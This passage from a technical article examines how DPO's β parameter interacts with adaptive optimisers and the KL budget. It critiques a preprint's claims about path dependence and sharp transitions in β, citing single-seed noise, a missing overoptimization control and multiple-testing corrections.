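where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. When β·s is much larger than ε, β cancels. When β·s is much smaller, the update shrinks in proportion to β, as in plain gradient descent. For one UltraFeedback run, Kruzhilov estimated that at the start of training the update loses 10% of its size at β ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ and half at β ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷. Values from 0.01 to 0.2 are thousands of times larger. RMSProp divides by the same kind of running average, so a dead zone is unlikely in the 2024 sweep at ordinary values of β.

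Even with the factor cancelled, β doesn't control the KL budget precisely. While βΔ is small, DPO's push on every pair is close to half its maximum whatever the value of β. At a margin of Δ = 20, the push is 0.45 of the maximum at β = 0.01 and 0.475 at β = 0.005, a difference of about 5%. With an adaptive optimiser, two such runs should end with similar KL, and the learning rate and number of updates would determine how far they moved. Lowering β further would then add almost nothing to the KL budget.

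Rafailov and colleagues report "clear dependencies" between β and the KL at the end of training, so their seven values of β did produce different amounts of drift. The hump in quality plotted against KL therefore still holds. Claims that rely on β alone are less certain, including the claim that IPO drifts less than DPO at the same β.

### Runs that reach the same β by different routes

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, preprint, January 2026) argues that the β values a run used earlier in training matter. If β reliably set the KL budget, they wouldn't matter once the run had trained long enough at its final β.

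Pollanen's study uses β in an unusual way, treating a larger β as stronger optimisation, or higher "alignment pressure". In the objective behind DPO, a larger β instead penalises drift more heavily, so the "high β" that Pollanen warns about is what other researchers would call a tight KL budget. Pollanen's reading has some basis, because the gradient is multiplied by β, and under plain gradient descent a larger β does produce larger updates at the start. But Pollanen used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which should cancel most of that factor at the values tested.

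Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter base models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run made 200 updates on batches of four pairs, so it used at most 800 pairs. The protocol doesn't specify the preference dataset.

The main measurements came from 14 short test questions covering logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. Each score is the log-probability per token of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model gives the correct answer the higher probability per token. Pollanen didn't report KL or have a judge compare written answers, so these results can't be placed on the curves of win rate against KL.

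Mistral-7B's average logic score was negative at both ends of the β range and between 0.04 and 0.16 at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen describes this as a sharp transition. But the sweep used a single seed, and the standard deviation of the logic score across five seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, so scores this small could easily change sign by chance. The average also covers only three questions, and at β = 0.010 the model favoured the correct answer to just one of them. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative at the settings reported, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly.

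Pollanen also reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at β = 0.02 for Mistral-7B while the logic score was strongly negative. In the paper's results, the logic score at that setting is −0.02, which is practically zero.

To test for path dependence, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B by two routes that both ended at β = 0.01, with five seeds each. The first route was 200 updates at β = 0.01. The second was 200 updates at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01.

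| Average score | 200 updates at 0.01 | 200 at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

All three scores were worse after the longer route. Pollanen takes this as evidence that early training at a higher β does lasting damage, and finds the result more striking because the longer route had twice as many updates. But overoptimization would produce the same result, because if quality falls once a model has trained for too long, 400 updates can be worse than 200 at any β. The comparison needed a third group that spent all 400 updates at β = 0.01, with KL measured at the end of every run.

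The statistical evidence is also weak. Neither of the p-values below 0.05 remains significant after a standard correction for three tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017. Pollanen's second test for logic, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.0625, the smallest value possible with five pairs. The difference therefore went the same way in every seed, but this test can't give stronger evidence with so few pairs.

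No other group appears to have published a replication of Pollanen's experiment, and the closest outside evidence is mixed. *LSC-DPO* adjusts β during training to keep βΔ near a target. Its runs reached similar values of σ(−βΔ) from different starting points, but their final scores differed by as much as 7.5 points. This suggests that early training can have lasting effects, although the runs may not have ended at the same β or KL.

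The same study also compared DPO at a fixed β with three preset schedules that changed β gradually. The fixed setting scored 19.2%, and the schedules scored 19.1%, 19.7% and 20.3%. These gaps are small enough to be sampling error, so changing β gradually made no detectable difference on this benchmark.
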